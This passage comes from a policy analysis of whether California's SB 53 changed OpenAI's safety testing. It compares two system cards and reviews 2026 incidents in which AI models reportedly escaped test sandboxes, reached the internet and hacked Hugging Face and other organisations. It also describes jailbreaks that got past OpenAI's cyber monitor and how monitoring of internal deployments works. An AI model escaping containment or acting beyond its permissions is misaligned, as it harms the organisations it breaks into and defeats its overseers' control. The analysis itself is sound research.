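The framework may also leave so much to OpenAI's discretion that following it changes little. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues argued this before the dispute in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). If they are right, even with SB 53 fully in force and OpenAI following its framework exactly, no particular safeguard would be guaranteed.

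### Two system cards, before and after the law

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes an earlier coding model. OpenAI published it on 18 November 2025, 79 days before the GPT-5.3-Codex card. Newsom had signed SB 53 by then, but the act had not yet taken effect. If the act changed what OpenAI tests or reports, the later card may show the change.

| Subject | November 2025 | February 2026 | Likeliest reason for the change |
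|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Five evaluations | Four of the same five | Unclear |
| Cyber capability | Three evaluations, with nine simulated attacks | The same three, with fifteen simulated attacks | Greater capability |
| AI self-improvement | Five evaluations, plus METR's tests | Two evaluations and nothing from METR | Unclear |
| Jailbreaks, prompt injection and malware requests | Separate sections with results | No separate sections, though OpenAI tests the cyber safeguards against jailbreaks | Partly the new focus on cyber safeguards |
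| Deception and sabotage | Tests by Apollo Research | Tests by Apollo Research | No real change |
| Government testers | None mentioned | US and UK institutes | Greater capability, or fuller reporting |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | A brief account | A long section on monitoring, access and attempts to break the safeguards | High classification |
| Internal deployment | No section | A section on misalignment and monitoring | High classification or SB 53 |

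The November card already contained the summaries that SB 53 requires, so OpenAI could comply in February without changing the card's format. Neither card mentions SB 53, but this is only weak evidence against the act's influence, because system cards are technical reports and OpenAI explained its legal compliance elsewhere.

The model's abilities explain the largest change well. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 per cent of the simulated attacks in the February set, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had said in November that it expected its models to reach High in cybersecurity soon, and its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions, had recommended investing faster in cyber safeguards.

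A comparison with OpenAI's own history is more convincing. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI built a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity and a second model decides whether a reply is too dangerous to show. OpenAI says this parallels what it built for ChatGPT agent, the first system it deployed with High capability in biology. It released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill and the EU's duties didn't yet apply. OpenAI therefore responded to a High classification in much the same way with and without a binding law, so the classification very likely led it to build the cyber monitor.

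The tests of that monitor aren't evidence of SB 53's influence either. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking it and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods that got past it on every sample request they tried. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its remaining safeguards were sufficient and released the model. OpenAI was candid in publishing these results, but it had published unflattering results before the act too.

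The section on internal deployment is the best candidate for an effect of SB 53. The law requires developers to cover internal use, and the earlier card had no such section. But the Preparedness Framework also ties internal deployment to High cyber capability, so the section would be unsurprising even without the law. OpenAI says it began monitoring internal use five months earlier, around September 2025. The bill passed at about that time, so OpenAI could have been anticipating it, but the company describes the monitoring as an extension of technical work it had done before releasing GPT-5.

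The later card contains less in some places. In November, METR estimated from its tests that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. In February, OpenAI based its case on the new model's lack of autonomy, and the card has no comparable outside estimate. SB 53 did not require one, but its absence is still evidence against the idea that the act led OpenAI to test more widely, unless METR did similar work that the card leaves out.

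### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's testing and safeguards changed much more after July 2026. According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped from a locked-down test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

The attack reopened the February dispute. Johnston argued that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. This objection is stronger than the earlier one because it relies on OpenAI's own reading of the clause. But it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy five months earlier, and OpenAI could reply that a cyber evaluation isn't a "large-scale internal deployment".

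OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then immediately paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it acted because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it didn't cite a law.

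The incident explains the scope of the first pause better than any law does. OpenAI stopped the kinds of work that could lead to another escape, a boundary that SB 53 doesn't draw. The incident also better explains the burden OpenAI accepted. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, and said the security work had delayed its research. A company wouldn't normally accept that to avoid SB 53's small fines. It was also awkward for OpenAI to admit, with regulators watching, that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run that used tools.

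A second incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it trained frontier models without live internet access and monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

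A researcher who found this monitoring in 2027 would struggle to show that SB 53 led to it, even though the act covers internal use, because the incidents also gave OpenAI a reason to expand its monitoring. Suppose that without the incidents, the probability of OpenAI expanding its monitoring by November would have been 0.3 under SB 53 and 0.1 without it, making the expansion three times as probable under the act. If the attack alone raised the probability to 0.90, and the act raised it further to 0.95, the ratio would be only 1.06, and the expansion would be very weak evidence of the act's effect.

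Other events in those weeks make it even harder to tell what caused OpenAI's changes. The European Commission gained its power to impose fines on 2 August, between the attack and OpenAI's announcement of its pauses. Five days later, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. California's lawsuit came two days before the November post and may have influenced what OpenAI chose to publish, but most of the changes in the post predate the lawsuit.

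Anthropic is a poor comparison because it also had security incidents. Its models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies attributed their pauses to security incidents, so neither case shows what a developer would have done that summer under SB 53 alone.

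The period between 1 January and the July attack is therefore the best one for studying how the act affected OpenAI's practice. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI ran this test itself and knew what it was looking for, so the system might do worse against a new kind of attack. But the result suggests that the lack of such monitoring mattered. SB 53 had been in force for six months without leading OpenAI to close this gap, which it closed within weeks of the attack.

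The attack may also increase SB 53's influence from now on. A company that has been subpoenaed and sued has more reason to expect enforcement, and may take the law more seriously than it did in February. The attack and the law would then be congruent explanations for OpenAI's later conduct.

### Practices that outsiders can't see

System cards can be misleading about when a practice began. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for about two months when it published its November card, but the card doesn't mention this. Someone who compared only the November and February cards would conclude that the monitoring began between them, and might attribute it to the law that took effect in that period.

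An outsider could also wrongly conclude that SB 53 had no effect. The act may have led OpenAI to check more of its staff's use of models, keep better records or delay an internal release without saying so in a system card. OpenAI calls the card's section on cyber safeguards a summary of a confidential report, and its reports to California on internal use aren't public. Suppose the probability of a hidden effect starts at 0.50 and an outsider would notice such an effect one time in ten. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to 0.47, even if we assume that nobody would report a change by mistake.

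The evidence against SB 53's influence is stronger for changes that would have been publicly visible. If OpenAI had amended its framework, it would have had to publish the new version. If it had applied full misalignment safeguards, it would have had good reason to announce them when critics said they were missing. It did neither that spring. The public evidence therefore makes it unlikely that the act led OpenAI to add a major safeguard to GPT-5.3-Codex before release, but it is of very little use for judging whether the act led to smaller changes inside the company.

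California's lawsuit could provide useful evidence if the court record eventually includes documents from before July. The confidential report on cyber safeguards would show whether OpenAI considered the misalignment clause, and the Safety Advisory Group's records might show who first noticed the wording. A January message from a lawyer asking whether SB 53 required the safeguards would be better evidence than anything in the two system cards.
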